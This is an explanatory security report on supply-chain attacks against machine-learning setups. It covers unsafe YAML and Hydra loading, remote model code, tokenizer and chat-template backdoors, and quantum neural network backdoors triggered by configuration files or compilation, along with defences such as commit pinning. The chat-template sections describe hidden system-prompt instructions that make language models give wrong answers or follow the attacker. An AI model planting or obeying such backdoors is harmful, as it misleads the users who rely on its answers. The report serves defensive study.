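The developer's file uses YAML, a common format for settings. YAML lets an author put a tag before a value to specify its type. PyYAML, a widely used Python library for reading YAML, has tags for Python's own types. A harmless one turns the list [224, 224] into a tuple, a list that the program can't alter. Other tags can create arbitrary Python objects, and creating an object may call a function with arguments taken from the file. PyYAML's safe loader rejects such tags and accepts only plain values such as text, numbers and lists.

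People have known about this danger for years, but it still turns up in training software. NVD's *CVE-2025-50460 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in version 3.3.0 of ms-swift, a framework for fine-tuning language models. One of its scripts loaded a YAML configuration file unsafely, so anyone who controlled the file could run commands on the user's machine. GitLab's *CVE-2025-50460* (2025) adds that the script used PyYAML's FullLoader, which is unsafe in versions 5.3.1 and older. The script is part of the project's tests, so an ordinary fine-tuning job would probably never run it. The recommended fix is to upgrade PyYAML and switch to the safe loader.

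The last line of the example file works differently. The value after `_target_` is ordinary text, so the safe loader accepts it, but a library called Hydra later looks up that text as the name of something in Python and calls it. If the text is `torch.optim.AdamW`, Hydra creates an optimiser, and the developer can try a different one by editing a single line of settings. If somebody put the name of Python's print function there instead, with a greeting as its argument, the program would print the greeting, and an attacker could call a harmful function in the same way.

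Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found this weakness in three libraries and published the details in January 2026. NVIDIA's NeMo is a framework for building and training models, Salesforce's Uni2TS supports models that forecast trends over time, and FlexTok, from researchers at Apple and a Swiss university, converts images into tokens. All three used Hydra to build parts of a model from settings that came with the weights. Their developers seem to have overlooked that Hydra's function accepts the name of anything Python can call, though they needed it only for a few of their own classes.

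A NeMo model is an archive that contains the weights and a YAML settings file. NeMo passed those settings to Hydra without checking them and before initializing the model. Hostile code could therefore run before the developer had a working model to inspect. Unit 42 believes the flaw had existed since at least 2020 and counted more than 700 models on Hugging Face in NeMo's format.

Uni2TS and FlexTok loaded weights only from safetensors files, but that didn't protect them. Uni2TS read the dangerous setting from a configuration file stored beside the weights, and FlexTok could read it either from such a file or from the metadata inside the safetensors file. Safetensors itself ran no code, but the library then treated the setting as a function to call.

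As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no sign that anyone had used these flaws in an attack. It had told the developers about them in April 2025, and all three projects released fixes. But in October 2025 it counted more than a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, almost 50 of which use Hydra in some way. Nobody has shown that most of these are vulnerable, and a library can use Hydra safely if it never passes untrusted settings to it.

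### Why a list of forbidden names fails

Such a library can use a blocklist to reject any setting that names a dangerous function, but an attacker can get around this because Python usually offers several names for the same function. If an approved package has imported a system library, a name that starts with the approved package can lead to a system function. Unit 42 bypassed Hydra's proposed blocklist this way, because the blocklist compared only the text of the name.

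NeMo's fix first requires each name in a configuration file to begin with an approved package name. It then looks up the name and checks that the result belongs to an expected class or comes from an approved module. This second check rejects a name that starts inside NeMo but leads to a system function.

Hydra itself received a vulnerability entry in August 2026. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-68508 Detail* (2026), version 1.3.4 blocks certain targets but has a setting that lets users override the block. The security company SecureLayer7, in its summary *CVE-2026-68508*, regards the block as an extra layer of defence and expects the real fix in Hydra 1.4, where the application must list the functions it needs. That list has to come from trusted code, because an attacker who could edit it along with the other settings would add a function to it. On 6 October 2026 four more Hydra vulnerabilities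 became public, at least two of which let an attacker bypass the block.

It is debatable whether the original fault was Hydra's. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Hydra-Core package* (2026) points out that an attack needs an application or a user to load malicious settings and pass them to Hydra. This makes little difference to the insurer's developer, because she does exactly that if she copies a stranger's malicious configuration file and runs it with a script that uses Hydra.

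Fixing the configuration route still leaves attackers other ways in. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA NeMo Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) reported in July that hostile code could run while NeMo read a checkpoint, a saved state of a training run.

### Code that comes with the model

Some models need code from their publisher. A configuration file can describe a standard design, such as 12 layers of a known type, but a new kind of layer requires Python code. The publisher puts that code in the model's repository, and an entry called `auto_map` in the configuration file links it to the model. The Transformers library will run the code only if the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true. The code then has the same access to the user's files and passwords as any other program the user starts.

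*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counted the models that come with such code on five sites. They made up 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories (1.74%) on Hugging Face, 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope. All 42 repositories in two small collections, PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab, relied on it. The researchers identified most of these repositories from a tag or from file names typical of such code, so the count may include some models that would load without it.

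A small share of repositories can still affect many users if people download them often. Siddiq and colleagues use the popular DeepSeek-R1 as their example of a model that comes with its own code. They also found that the number of new repositories with such code grew from a few dozen a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025.

They then traced which of the 128,487 Python files could run while a model loads, and checked those 67,009 files with four automatic tools. The results for Hugging Face are less worrying than they first look, given what the tools found.

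| Tool | Repositories flagged | What most of the findings were |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 2,824 (7.70%) | A common Python statement for checking assumptions (78% of findings) |
| Semgrep | 1,691 (4.60%) | Unsafe ways of loading saved objects (65% of the weaknesses it classified) |
| CodeQL | 1,894 (5.16%) | Comparisons that might leak a secret through their timing (98%) |
| YARA | 2,562 (6.98%) | Data resembling a file format for 3D drawings (83%) |

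Most of these findings reflect untidy programming or coincidence. Siddiq and colleagues say the YARA matches are not clear evidence of malware, and they report no confirmed attack. The Semgrep findings matter more, because code that loads pickled objects gives an attacker another way to attack. Bandit also found 3,803 places where the code unsafely downloads something else from Hugging Face, so a developer who has read the code in one repository may still run something from another.

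The `trust_remote_code` setting protects people only if they understand it. In 612 online discussions that Siddiq and colleagues selected and read, some developers believed that it only lets the program read a model's description. Others confused it with pinning a version, but a user who permits the code without pinning it also permits whatever the owner uploads later. None of the five sites runs such code in a sandbox, which would limit what the code can reach.

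Some programs allow a model's code to run without giving the user a choice. CraftedSignal's *InstructLab Arbitrary Code Execution via Malicious HuggingFace Model* (2026) describes a critical flaw in InstructLab, a tool for fine-tuning language models. Its training script always set `trust_remote_code` to true, so an attacker could run code on a user's machine just by persuading them to train with a malicious model.

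A similar problem has kept returning in vLLM, a program for running trained models. NVD's *CVE-2025-66448 Detail* reports that when a vLLM component found an `auto_map` entry in a model's configuration file, it fetched and ran code from the repository named there, even if the user had set `trust_remote_code` to false. A model could therefore look clean on inspection while its configuration file pointed to malicious code in another repository. The developers fixed this in version 0.11.1 and later fixed a broader version of the problem. OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities, then recorded two more vLLM files that hardcoded the setting to true, overriding the user's choice.

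### Tokenizers and chat templates

Other text files that come with a model can change its answers without running hostile code or altering its weights. One is the tokenizer's list matching pieces of text to numbers. *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023) shows how an attacker can replace the tokenizer with one that treats nearly all text normally but gives certain words the wrong numbers. If "deadline" were given the number for "brochure", a letter about a deadline would reach the model as a letter about a brochure. Fine-tuning with the altered tokenizer might undo some of the damage, since the model could learn from its training examples what the wrong numbers mean there.

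A chat template gives an attacker more freedom. Conversational language models take input in a particular layout, with markers for who is speaking and a system prompt at the top for general instructions. The template is a small program that converts a conversation into this layout. It can contain conditions, so an attacker's template can add an instruction to the system prompt whenever the user's message contains a certain phrase. The user doesn't see the added text, and the model has learned to give instructions in the system prompt high priority.

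In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this on 18 open models. Their trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. They put 500 factual questions to each model under four conditions. With the original template and no trigger, average accuracy was 89.6%. Using only the trigger or only the altered template changed it by an average of 1.7 percentage points. With both, accuracy fell to 14.8%. For example, one model correctly answered that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a priest, but with the trigger it answered a doctor.

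Unlike a backdoor trained into the weights, which usually lowers clean accuracy a little, the altered template does not affect it, because without the trigger it produces exactly the same text as the original. The attacker also needs no data, training or special hardware. In other tests, a hidden instruction to include the attacker's web address worked about 90% of the time when the address was visible, and 67% when the model had to encode it.

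The results varied more when models worked as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. On AgentDojo, a standard set of these tasks, the attack succeeded 61% of the time with one model and 69% with another, but only 19% with Qwen3-8B, which often focused on the user's request or ran out of space to finish its reasoning. Fogel and colleagues don't regard this as real protection, because when the attack succeeded, the model explicitly prioritized the hidden instruction in its reasoning.

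*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack that edits the template in the tokenizer files. They inserted an instruction to give a chosen label to any sentence containing a chosen word, which is close to what an attacker would want from the insurer's letter-sorter. The highest success rate they report across nine language models is 100%.

The two attacks have slightly different victims. Fogel and colleagues altered templates inside GGUF files, which package the weights, tokenizer and template together for people who run a finished model. The attack in *BadTemplate* uses tokenizer files, which a developer downloads to fine-tune a model. Fine-tuning changes the weights but normally leaves the template alone, so she may publish a letter-sorting model that still contains the attacker's instruction.

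Existing scanners detect these attacks poorly. Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, whose security scans raised no warning, and then removed them. The scans also raised no warning about Wang and colleagues' tokenizer files. Wang and colleagues also asked a language model to identify malicious templates, and it found only a small fraction of them. An earlier vulnerability had allowed templates to run commands on the user's machine, and programmers dealt with it by restricting what a template can do. Those restrictions don't stop a template from adding a sentence to the system prompt, because templates normally add text.

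Comparing the template with the original publisher's version should work better, because it would reveal the added lines at once, even if the attacker had disguised them. Fogel and colleagues worry that it would also flag the many honest organisations that customise their templates, which they think makes the method impractical on a large scale.

Figures from Fogel and colleagues suggest that a site such as Hugging Face might be able to have someone read every template. They counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories, but only 3,130 distinct templates among them. At 15 minutes each, one person could read them all in about 20 working weeks, and the site would then only have to examine new ones. A tired reader could still miss a well-disguised condition in a template hundreds of lines long. When Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM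 Studio, which makes software for running models at home, neither committed to a fix.

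## How can a configuration file activate a backdoor in a quantum neural network?

A chat template can change a model's answers without modifying its weights. In quantum machine learning, a file that describes the hardware could do the same, and the user's software may fetch a new copy for every job.

A quantum neural network (QNN) is a quantum circuit with adjustable gate angles. Training tunes these angles as it does the weights of an ordinary network. Researchers have tried QNNs on image, language and financial tasks, but mostly on very small versions of them.

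### Qubits, gates and pulses

A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where the amplitudes α and β are complex numbers with |α|² + |β|² = 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². Measurement also destroys the combination, so a program runs the same circuit many times and estimates the probabilities from the counts.

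The state of one qubit corresponds to a point on the Bloch sphere, a globe with |0⟩ at the north pole and |1⟩ at the south pole. The rotation gates RX(φ) and RY(φ) turn this globe by the angle φ around the X axis and the Y axis, respectively. Both axes pass through the equator, at right angles to each other. A rotation moves every point on the surface except the two where its axis comes out. Other gates act on two qubits, such as CNOT, which flips one qubit if the other is |1⟩.

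A QNN that classifies images has three parts. The encoding layer turns the input into a quantum state. In a common method called angle encoding, each number x in the input rotates one qubit by RY(2x), which takes |0⟩ to cos(x)|0⟩ + sin(x)|1⟩. The second part is a block of rotations and two-qubit gates. Training changes only this block, using an ordinary computer to adjust its angles to lower the loss. Finally, the program measures the qubits and converts the results into a probability for each class.

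Quantum computers are expensive, so most users rent time on one through a cloud service. Analogue pulses control the machine, so a compiler has to translate each gate into pulses of a certain duration, amplitude and shape. *QTrojan* (Chu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a setup in which this compiler runs on the user's own computer and reads a configuration file for the chosen machine. The file gives the machine's supported pulse durations, maximum amplitude, number of pulse channels, and the calibration values that correct for its current errors.

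The user needs a fresh copy of this file because the right calibration values change over time, even for a single machine. The input is also part of the circuit, so each new image changes the angles in the encoding layer and the compiler has to run again. It should use the latest file each time to keep errors low. An attacker who can alter the file therefore has a chance to interfere with every prediction, long after training has ended.

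### How QTrojan erases the input

QTrojan requires changes to both the circuit and the configuration file. The attacker first publishes a QNN circuit with a few extra gates around its encoding layer. A victim who doesn't know how to design her own circuit downloads it and trains it on her own data, and at this stage the extra gates have no effect. Later, the attacker adds a few lines to the configuration file, disguised as calibration values for the encoding layer. These lines set the angles of the extra gates, which activates the backdoor. The compiler and the quantum computer work correctly throughout.

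Each qubit gets three extra gates, with an RX gate before the encoding and an RX gate followed by an RY gate after it. The malicious lines in the configuration file set the gates' angles to π/2, 3π/2 and θ, where the attacker chooses θ. If the file is unaltered, the angles are presumably zero.

The table below follows one qubit for two inputs, with θ = 2.4. Each pair gives the amplitudes of |0⟩ and |1⟩, leaving out any factor the two amplitudes share because it doesn't affect a measurement.

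| Stage | Input x = 0.5 | Input x = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor off, after the encoding RY(2x) | (0.88, 0.48) | (0.36, 0.93) |
| Backdoor on, after RX(π/2) | (0.71, −0.71i) | (0.71, −0.71i) |
| Backdoor on, after the encoding RY(2x) | (0.71, −0.71i) | (0.71, −0.71i) |
| Backdoor on, after RX(3π/2) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Backdoor on, after RY(2.4) | (0.36, 0.93) | (0.36, 0.93) |

If the qubit were measured at this point with the backdoor off, 23% of runs would give a 1 for the first input and 87% would for the second. With the backdoor on, 87% of runs would give a 1 for either input.

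The first RX gate causes this by moving the qubit from the north pole to a point where the Y axis meets the equator. The encoding rotates the qubit around the Y axis, so the qubit stays at that point whatever x is. Algebraically, RY(2x) multiplies both amplitudes by the same factor, e^(ix), which no measurement can detect. The second RX gate completes a full turn (π/2 + 3π/2 = 2π) and returns the qubit to the north pole. The last gate then puts it in the state the attacker chose. When this happens on every qubit, the trained block receives the same state for every image.

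The extra gates add no running time, so a user would not notice them by timing her jobs. Chu and colleagues compiled the encoding layer with and without the gates. Both pulse sequences took 320 of the machine's time units, though their amplitudes differed slightly.

The argument is weaker for dense angle encoding, which stores two numbers in each qubit. The second number normally sets a rotation around the vertical axis, which moves a point on the equator, so the attack should erase only half of the input. But Chu and colleagues report that it reduced the predictions of a network with this encoding to a flat line, when they should have followed a sine curve. They don't explain why the second number had no effect.

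### What the QTrojan experiments found

Chu and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, far too many for a small quantum circuit, so they reduced it to 16 numbers, one for each qubit. They ran the tests on an ordinary computer that simulated an IBM quantum computer and its noise. For comparison, they planted another backdoor by data poisoning, with one qubit of the input as the trigger.

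| Task | Accuracy of the clean network | Data poisoning: clean accuracy | Data poisoning: attack success rate | QTrojan: clean accuracy | QTrojan: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits (0 and 1) | 98.25% | 91.56% | 99.5% | 98.25% | 100% |
| Four digits (0 to 3) | 58.6% | 43% | 68.75% | 58.6% | 100% |

Data poisoning lowers clean accuracy because a small circuit has too few adjustable angles to learn both the real task and the backdoor well. With QTrojan, the network never learns the backdoor, and QTrojan's gates are off when the configuration file is unaltered, so clean accuracy doesn't change.

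The 100% success rate also follows from the design. If every image reaches the trained block as the same state, the network gives every image the same label, so the attack succeeds on all of them or, if θ leads to the wrong label, on none. The table therefore shows that a suitable θ existed for each task, which is a weaker result than 100% success on many different inputs would be. The 21% improvement in clean accuracy that the paper claims for QTrojan is relative, and the average gain over data poisoning is about 11 percentage points.

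A smaller version of the attack uses only the first RX gate, on a few of the qubits. With two digits, one such gate gave a success rate of 100%. With four digits, the success rate was 61% with one gate, 73% with two, 81% with three and 100% with four. An attacker may therefore need to hide only four extra gates in a 16-qubit circuit.

### Why retraining doesn't remove the gates

Retraining with clean data can weaken an ordinary backdoor because it changes the weights that store it. QTrojan's gates lie outside the middle block of the circuit, the part that training adjusts. Even after repeated retraining, a malicious configuration file will still erase the input before it reaches that block.

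But retraining could change which label comes out. The attacker picks θ so that the trained block gives the resulting state a particular label, and the right θ depends on the angles that the victim's training produced. Chu and colleagues say that the attacker needs neither the training data nor any details of the training, but they don't explain how such an attacker would find the right θ. For a well-known task, the attacker could train a similar network and hope that the victim's behaves the same way. For a private task, the attacker might have to guess, and a wrong guess would spoil the predictions but not produce the intended label.

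### Adding a NOT gate through the configuration file

*Quantum Properties Trojans (QuPTs) for Attacking Quantum Neural Networks* (Bhowmik, Humble and Thapliyal, 2025) describes a malicious circuit with one extra qubit that controls a group of attack gates. The qubit normally stays at 0, and the attack gates do nothing. To activate them, the attacker alters the configuration file so that the compiler adds a pulse equivalent to a NOT gate at the start, which flips the extra qubit to 1.

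A compiler might remove a qubit that appears to do nothing, so the attacker connects it to the rest of the circuit with a pair of CNOT gates. Bhowmik and colleagues say these gates keep the qubit in place without meaningfully affecting the result.

The experiments used two kinds of attack gates. The first is a long series of gates, each followed by its inverse. On a perfect machine they would cancel out, but on a real one each gate adds a little error. The second is a Hadamard gate on every qubit, which does damage even on a perfect machine because it mixes the amplitudes so that some grow and others shrink.

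| Simulator | Accuracy without an attack | With added noise | With Hadamard gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| With the noise of an IonQ machine | 65% | 57% | 50% |

The largest drop in accuracy was from 65% to 50%. This is 15 percentage points, or the 23% relative loss given in the abstract. The network had only two digits to distinguish, so guessing would also give 50%. Under the Hadamard attack, it labelled every image as 0.

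This is weak evidence, because the network was inaccurate even before the attack. Bhowmik and colleagues tested it on 200 images, and their figures imply that on the noisy simulator it recognised all 100 zeros but only 30 of the 100 ones. The Hadamard attack made it misclassify those 30 too. QTrojan's clean network had 98.25% accuracy on the same pair of digits.

The paper also reports the AUC, which distinguishes the two attacks more clearly. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen 1 a higher score than a randomly chosen 0. It was 0.92 before the attacks, so the network could tell the digits apart well but had a badly placed cutoff between them. Added noise lowered the AUC only to 0.90, so moving the cutoff might have recovered much of the lost accuracy. Hadamard gates lowered it to 0.39, and moving the cutoff would not have helped.

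This attack gives the attacker less control than QTrojan does. It ruins the predictions, but it has no equivalent of θ for choosing the label.

### Backdoors that compilation activates

In *QTrojan*, the compiler follows false instructions. *QDoor* (2023), by some of the same researchers, describes a different kind of attack, which works with a genuine configuration file and relies on small changes that the compiler makes to every circuit.

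Two-qubit gates are the main source of errors on current machines. The paper gives an error rate of 1.8% per gate on an IBM machine. If errors are independent, a circuit with 32 of these gates runs without such an error about 56% of the time, and a circuit with 16 about 75% of the time. Many users therefore let the compiler replace the circuit with a shorter one that does nearly the same thing. A setting called ε limits how much the two circuits may differ. In one example from the paper, raising ε from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻² cut the number of two-qubit gates from 32 to 16, and the shorter circuit was more accurate on the real task.

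The *QDoor* attacker publishes a network that is already trained. During training, the attacker repeatedly compiles the circuit and lowers a loss with three aims. The original circuit should classify ordinary images correctly, it should also classify images with the trigger correctly, and the compiled circuit should give images with the trigger the attacker's label. In simplified form, the loss is

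ℓ(f(x), y) + λ[α ℓ(f(x*), y) + β ℓ(f̂(x*), y*)]

where f is the original circuit, f̂ the compiled one, x* an image with the trigger, y the correct label and y* the attacker's. The numbers λ, α and β balance the three aims. The compiler can produce several equally short circuits, so the attacker adds up the part in square brackets over all of them.

On two MNIST digits, the original circuit had a clean accuracy of 96.4% and an attack success rate of zero. After compilation with ε = 10⁻², the attack success rate was 100% on one IBM machine, with a clean accuracy of 96.1%, and 92.6% on a noisier one, with a clean accuracy of 94.7%. With four digits, the attack success rates on the two machines were only 68.6% and 62.7%, respectively. A user who scans the circuit before compiling it will find no backdoor, because the trigger has no effect at that point.

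The attacker has to predict the user's settings, but only approximately. On the less noisy machine, the backdoor worked well for ε between 10⁻³ and 0.1, while on the noisier one, only 10⁻² and 0.1 activated it reliably.

*QDoor* criticises QTrojan for misclassifying every input and for working properly only with angle encoding. Both points are fair, but its direct comparison is flawed because it gives QTrojan a clean accuracy of 0%, which means the backdoor was always on. In the real attack, the backdoor stays off until the configuration file changes. Even with the backdoor on, a network that labels every input as 1 would be right about the inputs that really are 1s, so 0% is possible only if the test excluded them.

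Compilers for ordinary neural networks can activate a backdoor too. They reorder operations, and because computers round numbers, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, measured differences of less than a millionth between original and compiled models. They built models that amplify these differences at one layer when the trigger is present. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation with unmodified commercial compilers, the attack succeeded 100% of the time, and predictions on clean inputs stayed the same. Fine-tuning lowered the success rate to between 5% and 24%, still above the rate in clean models. In 31 of 100 popular models that nobody had tampered with, the researchers also found patterns that made the compiled model disagree with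 the original. They searched for these patterns starting from inputs on which the model's top two predictions were almost tied, so the result doesn't show that ordinary users often encounter the problem.

*QNBAD* (Chu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses a machine's noise as the trigger. It targets circuits that estimate molecular energies or solve optimisation problems, rather than classifiers. Users often run these circuits at several artificially raised noise levels and extend the resulting curve back to zero noise. The attacker trains the circuit so that this curve bends the wrong way on one particular machine with particular compiler settings. On four IBM machines, the average error rose by a factor of 1.68 to 11.7, depending on the machine and the version of the attack. The largest factor came from a machine whose error was very small at first and rose from 0.007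 to 0.081. On another machine, the error rose from 0.448 to 1.445.

### How realistic is the threat?

QTrojan's attacker has to control both the circuit and the configuration file, which come from different places. The circuit comes from a stranger on the internet, which is plausible. The configuration file comes from the company that runs the quantum computer, and Chu and colleagues assume that this company's servers are trustworthy. They also assume that the attacker can alter the file, but they don't say how. The attacker would need to change it on the user's computer or in transit, or get the user to download it from somewhere else. An encrypted connection to the provider makes changes in transit difficult. An attacker with access to the user's computer could simply change the results when they come back.

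A malicious circuit file might provide that access. Qiskit, IBM's software for building quantum circuits, can save a circuit to a file and load it again. A vulnerability in the loading step, CVE-2025-2000, was made public in 2025. It let a specially made file run Python code on the computer that loaded it, much as a pickle file can, whether or not the circuit contained a backdoor. That code could give QTrojan the access it lacks by rewriting configuration files each time they arrive. No published attack has combined the two, and an attacker who could already run code on the machine would have simpler options.

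The attack also depends on where the compiler turns gates into pulses. IBM reportedly withdrew users' control over pulses in 2025. If users can send only gates and the provider converts them to pulses on its own servers, a false calibration value on the user's computer never reaches the quantum computer. QTrojan as Chu and colleagues describe it would then fail, although it could still apply to a provider that accepts pulses from users. A false file could still do some harm at the gate level, because compilers also use hardware information to choose physical qubits. An attacker could steer the circuit to bad qubits, which would make the results worse but wouldn't let the attacker choose the label.

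QTrojan would also be hard to keep secret for long. Once the malicious file is in use, every image gets the same label, so a user who classifies a mixture of digits and sees only ones will suspect a fault. The attacker could avoid this by altering the file for just one job. That might be enough if a single prediction is valuable, but the attacker would have to know when that job would run.

All these experiments used small tasks, such as classifying handwritten digits, that an ordinary computer can do easily. Users therefore have little reason to run these networks, and the attacks matter mainly if larger QNNs become useful. The QTrojan and QuPT results come entirely from simulation, though *QDoor* and *QNBAD* report results from IBM machines. Nobody has reported an attack of this kind on a real user.

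Data poisoning may be an easier way to attack a QNN. Chu and colleagues argued for QTrojan partly because poisoning worked badly on small quantum circuits, but *HarmQ* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a trigger that makes it work well. Ordinary triggers, such as a small bright patch, largely disappear when software shrinks the image to fit the available qubits. Quantum circuits also learn smooth patterns more easily than sharp ones. HarmQ's trigger is a faint wave across the whole image, which survives the shrinking and is easier for the circuit to learn.

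In simulations with four classes of images, this attack usually succeeded more than 99% of the time. Accuracy on clean images mostly fell by less than a percentage point, though in one case by about three. The older patch trigger succeeded only 2.8% of the time on images of digits. Fifteen rounds of fine-tuning on clean data reduced HarmQ's success rate from 99.95% to 84.8%.

Poisoning some of the training data is easier than controlling both a circuit and a calibration file. Zhang and colleagues go further and call the access that QTrojan and *QDoor* require unrealistic, arguing that cloud users can't modify circuits and can only supply data and choose from preset options. That overstates the restriction, since *QDoor* and *QNBAD* both report running their own circuits on IBM machines.

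### Published defences

*QTrojan* devotes one sentence to defence, suggesting that methods for finding malicious circuits in ordinary computer chips may help. *QDoor* is more specific and suggests two defences. The user can retrain the downloaded network on her own data, which changes the angles that store the backdoor, but she needs some skill to avoid losing accuracy. She can also run a backdoor detector on the compiled circuit, since a detector finds nothing in the original. The paper doesn't test either defence against its own attack.

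*QNBAD* tests a defence in which users run the same circuit under different compiler settings. In an experiment on one molecule, changing any one of four settings (the machine, the choice of qubits, their initial arrangement or the method of routing operations between them) brought the error back close to that of a clean circuit, with a difference of only 0.01 in one case. Users who compare results from several settings could therefore notice that one is wrong. This requires extra compilation and machine time, and an unsuitable setting can add its own errors.

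*QSentry* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes the most developed detector. It groups the network's measurement results for many inputs by similarity. Clean images form large groups, one for each class, and images with a trigger should form a small separate group, which the detector flags.

Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, for the attack that the paper calls QTrojan was 71.4% when the attacker had altered 1% of the images in one class, 80.6% at 5% and 88.5% at 10%. The underlying counts are more encouraging than these modest-looking scores.

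| Share of altered images | Altered images among 1,000 | Images flagged | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 9 | 71.4% |
| 5% | 25 | 37 | 80.6% |
| 10% | 50 | 63 | 88.5% |

These numbers are consistent only if the detector found every altered image and also flagged 4, 12 and 13 clean ones. The result at the lowest rate is based on five altered images.

In this test, Wang and colleagues used a modified version of QTrojan that added RY gates only for the altered images and needed no configuration file. In the original attack, a malicious file changes the result for every image in the same way, so all the results would fall into one group and there would be no small group to find. *QSentry* therefore doesn't show that its method can detect a backdoor that a configuration file activates. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the detector needs many measurements, that they tested it mainly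 on small two-class tasks, and that an attacker could design a trigger to evade it.

### Checks that follow from how QTrojan works

None of these papers tests the checks below against a malicious configuration file. They are inferences from the way the attack works.

The simplest test is to include a few images with known labels in every job. QTrojan gives every image the same label, so one image labeled 0 and one labeled 1 would usually reveal it. The compiler must use the same configuration file for the known images as for the real ones. Otherwise, an attacker could alter only the file used for the real ones. This test would not catch QDoor, which changes the labels only of images with the trigger.

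A user could also compare the circuit gate by gate with a trusted copy of the same design, a check similar to the signed computation graphs that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed for ordinary training code. Three extra gates on every qubit would be obvious. But a trusted copy is hard to find, because the victim took the circuit from a stranger. Chu and colleagues point out that automated searches now design many QNN circuits, that people find the results hard to understand, and that even randomly connected gates can perform well. A reviewer may therefore not know which gates are out of place.

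Even without a trusted copy, the user can check where each gate gets its angle. In a normal circuit, each angle comes from the input, from training, or from the designer, so a gate that takes its angle from a calibration file is suspicious in itself. For angle encoding, the user can also calculate what the compiled pulses do to each qubit before the trained block. This requires only a two-by-two matrix for each qubit, so it would be quick even for a large circuit.

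Checking the calibration values could also work, but the limits must be tight. Both π/2 and 3π/2 are ordinary angles, so a rule that accepts anything between zero and a full turn would miss them. Comparing each value with the one in the previous file would be better. According to *QNBAD*, pulse settings usually remain stable for weeks or even months, while error rates and qubit frequencies can change noticeably within days. A jump from zero to π/2 should therefore stand out.

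A tight limit of this kind would preserve nearly all of the input. If the first RX gate turns the qubit by an angle a, the part of its state that depends on the input shrinks by a factor of cos(a), so nothing is left at a = π/2. If the check allows a change of at most 0.1 radians (about six degrees), the factor is at least 0.995. The attacker could still use the later gates to shift the result slightly, which might change the label of an image near the network's decision boundary.

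*QNBAD*'s method of comparing settings could also be adapted for QTrojan. The user would compile the same image with today's configuration file and with last week's. The results should mostly agree, though the older file's might be slightly noisier. If only today's file is malicious, it will give the same result for every image, while the older file's results will vary. If the attacker has been altering the files for more than a week, both runs will be wrong in the same way.

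For *QDoor*, the two runs should use different values of ε, one close to zero so that the compiled circuit behaves like the original. The two compiled circuits would disagree only on images that contain the trigger, so the user would have to run both during normal use. The more exact circuit also needs more two-qubit gates and makes more mistakes, which would cause false alarms.

The last option is for providers to sign each configuration file. Pinning a file's hash doesn't work when the file is supposed to change at each calibration, because a genuine new file won't match the old hash. With signatures, the user can accept any new file the provider has approved.

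The signed file should also name the machine and include an expiry time. Otherwise an attacker could send the user an old file with a genuine signature. An old file could make results less accurate, though it wouldn't contain QTrojan's lines. It might also help a *QNBAD* attacker if its calibration data led the compiler to choose the qubits for which the attacker had trained the circuit. A provider that recalibrates every day could let each file expire after about a day, and the user's software could refuse any file older than the last one it accepted.

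The compiler itself should check the signature when it reads the file, because hostile code on the user's computer could change the file after an earlier check. The signature won't help if that code can also change the compiler. It also won't help if somebody alters the calibration values inside the provider's systems before the provider signs them. The user would then have to rely on known images and on comparisons with older files.

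## Which checks can be made before a training run starts?

The insurer's developer can check most of her setup before training, without relying on anyone else's signature. The quick checks should come first because they leave fewer files for the slow ones. She pins the exact version of everything she downloads, checks the settings, and refuses file formats that can run code. She then scans the remaining files and test-loads them on an isolated machine. Finally, she runs a short training job whose correct results she already knows.

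### Pinning, and names that change hands

The line `base_model: example-lab/small-letter-model` in her configuration file specifies an owner and a model but no version, so the program fetches the latest version on the owner's main branch. The account name may also belong to someone new. Unit 42 found that after somebody deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register its name and upload a different model under the old address.

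If example-lab deleted its account, the developer's download would fail and she would notice, unless a stranger had already recreated the model. A transfer is harder to notice. If example-lab moves its models to a new account and then deletes the old one, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so her script keeps working. If a stranger then registers the old name and uploads a model there, that model takes precedence over the redirect, and her script loads the stranger's weights without failing.

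Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer Hugging Face models for deployment, both listed models whose owners had deleted their accounts. For each service, Unit 42 researchers registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a model that opened a connection back to them. Both services deployed the uploaded model, which gave the researchers access to the environment where it ran. On Google's service, that environment was a container with limited access. Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and now searches daily for models without an owner and blocks their deployment. Unit 42 also found account names that could be registered again in thousands of open-source projects.

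Pinning to a commit closes this gap. In the Transformers library it takes one extra argument:

```python
AutoModel.from_pretrained(
    "example-lab/small-letter-model",
    revision="9c41d7e05b3a862f1e4d90c7ab5826f3d1e07b94",
)
```

Git computes a commit's identifier from the repository's contents and history, so a stranger who takes over the name can't put different files behind the same identifier, and the download fails instead. Unit 42 recommends that firms scan important models and then keep copies in storage they control, so that a failed download doesn't interrupt a project.

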